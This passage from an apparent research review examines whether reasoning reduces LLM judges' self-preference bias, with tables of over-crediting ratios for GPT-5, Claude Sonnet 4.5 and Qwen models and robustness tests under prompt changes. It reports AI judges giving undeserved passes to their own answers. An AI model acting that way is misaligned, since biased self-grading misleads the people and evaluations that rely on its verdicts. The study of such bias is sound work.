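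These before-and-after comparisons are rough, because the two sets of results seem to count different items. For Qwen2.5-7B, the listed sample of wrong answers grows from 29 without reasoning to 148 with it on MATH500, and from 111 to 852 on MMLU. The larger samples may count a question once for each rival, which would make the tests overstate statistical significance. The extra excess in mathematics may also come from proxies that gave different wrong answers, as in the invented example. The team ran its check with matching wrong answers only on the main experiment.

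### More effort from the same model

Pombal and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the models marked IFEval criteria one at a time. A ratio above 1 means the judge is more lenient with its own answers.

| Judge | Effort | Accuracy | Over-crediting ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Default | 91% | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) |
| GPT-5 | Low | 90% | 1.71 (0.73–2.78) |
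| GPT-5 | Medium | 91% | 1.48 (0.46–2.55) |
| GPT-5 | High | 92% | 1.60 (0.57–2.82) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Default | 84% | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Low | 92% | 1.56 (1.15–2.08) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Medium | 92% | 1.55 (1.12–2.06) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | High | 92% | 1.63 (1.14–2.25) |

More effort didn't reduce the ratio for either judge. For GPT-5, the intervals at all four settings are wide and overlap heavily, so the differences between its ratios could easily be due to chance.

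Claude's results are more informative. Its accuracy rose eight points between the default and low settings, then stayed the same, which suggests that the default involved little or no extended reasoning. The ratio followed the same pattern, so the main contrast is probably between reasoning and not reasoning rather than between low and high effort. The ratio for other models in Claude's family also rose, from 1.10 at the default to 1.53 at high effort.

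A judge's ratio can rise even as it gives fewer undeserved passes. Suppose that without reasoning, Claude wrongly passed 40% of failures, both its own and other models'. If reasoning cut this to 28% for its own answers and 18% for other models', its ratio would rise from 1 to 1.56, although it would be stricter with everyone. Pombal's team reports only the ratios for each effort level, so it isn't clear whether this happened. The intervals for default and low effort also overlap, and IFEval tests an unusual skill. Reasoning lets a judge count words or commas step by step, but it may help much less with judging a medical answer.

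### Models trained to reason

The evidence from open-ended tasks is weaker, partly because it isn't clear that the reasoning models reasoned before judging. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues compared three models built on Qwen2.5-32B, each judging its own AlpacaEval answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In their standard method, the judge outputs only the letter A or B, so the results may reflect training in reasoning rather than reasoning before each verdict.

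| Judge | Win rate it gave itself | Win rate from the gold panel | DBG score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (ordinary) | 62.8% | 60.2% | 2.6 |
| R1-trained Qwen 32B | 53.8% | 49.0% | 4.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.0% | 92.4% | 0.6 |

On 500 questions, the gap between the ordinary model and the R1-trained one is only 11 answers. QwQ-32B's gold win rate was already 92.4%, so its score could not have exceeded 7.6 points, which may be why it looks almost unbiased. Applying the study's σ formula to the win rates gives QwQ and the ordinary model nearly equal biases, about 0.09 and 0.11, and the R1-trained model a larger one, about 0.19. The safest conclusion is that training a model to reason didn't reliably remove its self-preference.

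Yang and colleagues found biases in both directions when judges compared answers of similar quality. Qwen 3 235B Thinking had a bias of +0.124 towards its own answers, while DeepSeek-R1 scored −0.097 and Kimi K2 Thinking −0.102. The negative scores are weak evidence that R1 and Kimi underrate their own answers. When one answer was clearly better, R1 picked it only 55% of the time and Kimi 51%, close to guessing, and both models' verdicts depended heavily on the order of the answers. These are strong models, so they may have judged poorly because the prompt asked for a single-letter verdict.

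The closest to a controlled comparison is between the Thinking and ordinary versions of Qwen 3 235B. The ordinary version had a bias of +0.090, and the gap between the two is only about as large as the likely sampling error. The Thinking version had a higher measured bias only because its baseline was lower. It firmly chose its own answer in 47.6% of pairs, slightly less often than the ordinary version, which did so in 50.4%. Yang's team suggests that stronger reasoning may make a model more confident in its own solutions, but these overall figures don't support that.

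The same study also tested a chain-of-thought prompt on the four judges it had used for its five-dimension prompt. Having the judges explain their reasoning before giving a verdict sometimes made the bias slightly worse. This fits the idea that reasoning helps less when neither answer contains a clear mistake.

### Evidence on other biases

Turning reasoning on and off in the same model allows a cleaner test than comparing two models. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) did this with three small Qwen 3 models. It tested their accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, and showed them every pair in both orders. The study didn't measure self-preference.

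Reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by 10.5 percentage points and used 1.8 times as much computation. Accuracy rose from 77.1% to 96.1% on the reasoning tasks and from 60.1% to 78.8% on difficult chat comparisons. Even with reasoning, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, lacked the ability to reach 50% on difficult chat and safety comparisons.

Reasoning wasn't always the best remedy. On safety questions, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 87.7% with reasoning and 95.3% with a rubric instead. Safety decisions often depend on a particular policy, which a judge can't work out from the answers alone.

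Jayarao and colleagues then checked whether irrelevant changes altered this model's verdicts. Higher scores mean more consistency:

| Change to the prompt | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order of the answers | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Claiming that most people prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Naming an answer's author | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Mentioning a demographic identity | 87.8% | 93.2% |
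| Adding an irrelevant story | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Lengthening the worse answer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

Naming the author is the closest of these tests to self-preference, because the possible names were Qwen3, ChatGPT and a human expert. Reasoning also helped least on this test. On difficult chat comparisons, consistency fell from 85.7% to 83.7% with reasoning, although the paper claims improvement in every category. The paper combines the results for the three names, so it doesn't show whether the Qwen3 judge responded differently to its own name. Better resistance to other biases is therefore only indirect evidence that reasoning reduces self-preference.

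### Showing the judge an answer's reasoning

The answers being judged may also contain reasoning, and plausible steps can make a wrong result more convincing. The teams led by Wei-Lin Chen and Zhi-Yuan Chen both removed reasoning models' long traces before judging. Wei-Lin Chen's team did this to keep length from influencing the verdicts, and left the brief explanations in the final answers.

Their results therefore don't show how judges would treat complete traces. A trace could reveal the exact step where an answer went wrong. It could also make the answer look more thorough or, if the rival's answer had no trace, help a judge recognise the answer as its own.

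Visible reasoning can sway a judge toward the wrong answer or the right one. In the mathematics test by Zheng and colleagues, wrong solutions misled GPT-4. In Mahbub and Feng's study, the three stronger judges were more willing to accept the rival's correct choice when the reasoning was in the judge's own style.

The test with lengthened answers is also relevant, because a full trace makes an answer much longer. The reasoning judge did better than the ordinary one on that test, but it was still the reasoning judge's weakest result in the table, so reasoning before the verdict doesn't make it safe to leave long traces in the answers.

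### Fewer wrong verdicts or less favouritism

Separating these two aims resolves part of the conflict, because a judge can become more accurate while the gap between how it treats its own mistakes and how it treats other models' mistakes grows. Roytburg and colleagues' mathematics results have this pattern, and Claude's results on IFEval may too.

The distinction doesn't explain why the raw rates differ between the two short-chain experiments. On MATH500, Wei-Lin Chen's team reports an average fall of 21 points, while the retest found a fall of less than one point. The two teams used nearly identical prompts and the same five judges, and neither subtracted a baseline from its figure.

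The studies' different samples may explain more of the gap between their results than their different scales do. A split verdict counts as a tie on Chen's scale but as about half a self-choice on Roytburg's, so the results would diverge if reasoning made verdicts depend more on order. But Jayarao and colleagues found that reasoning made a newer Qwen model's verdicts depend less on order, so the scales are a doubtful explanation.

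A decisive test would have each judge assess the same wrong answers with and without reasoning first, and count separately how often it chose its own answer, declared a tie or gave the correct verdict. The test would also use proxies that had made the same mistake as the judge. If reasoning reduced the judge's support for its own answers more than for the proxies' answers, it would be reducing favouritism.

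Reasoning is still worth trying if the main goal is fewer wrong verdicts on checkable tasks, although the retest shows that the gain isn't guaranteed. It works worst when the judge confidently reaches the same wrong result twice, and adding a verified reference answer helps in that case. The two may work well together, because in Lee and colleagues' tests with altered references, the reasoning version of Qwen 3 30B followed a reference that contradicted its own knowledge much more often than the ordinary version did.
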